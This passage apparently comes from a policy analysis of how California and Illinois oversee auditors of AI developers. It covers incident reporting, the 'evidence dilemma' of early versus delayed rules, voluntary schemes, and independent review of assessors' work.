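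An auditor who knows from incident reports about a recent security breach will ask better questions when a company says its controls are effective. Illinois collects such reports but hasn't clearly asked its auditors to check whether the reports are complete.

Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may entrench methods that don't work, but waiting leaves people unprotected. California's choice to gather evidence first is a reasonable way to avoid entrenching bad methods, but it does less to protect people in the meantime. A voluntary scheme may also attract mainly companies that are already careful, so legislators would learn little about the others.

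Desai's conditions include minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of assessors' work. California has begun to address the first two. Neither California nor Illinois provides for independent review, in which someone would repeat a sample of the auditors' work, as engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Illinois charges large developers a fee to cover the cost of running its Act, and could pay for such checks in the same way.
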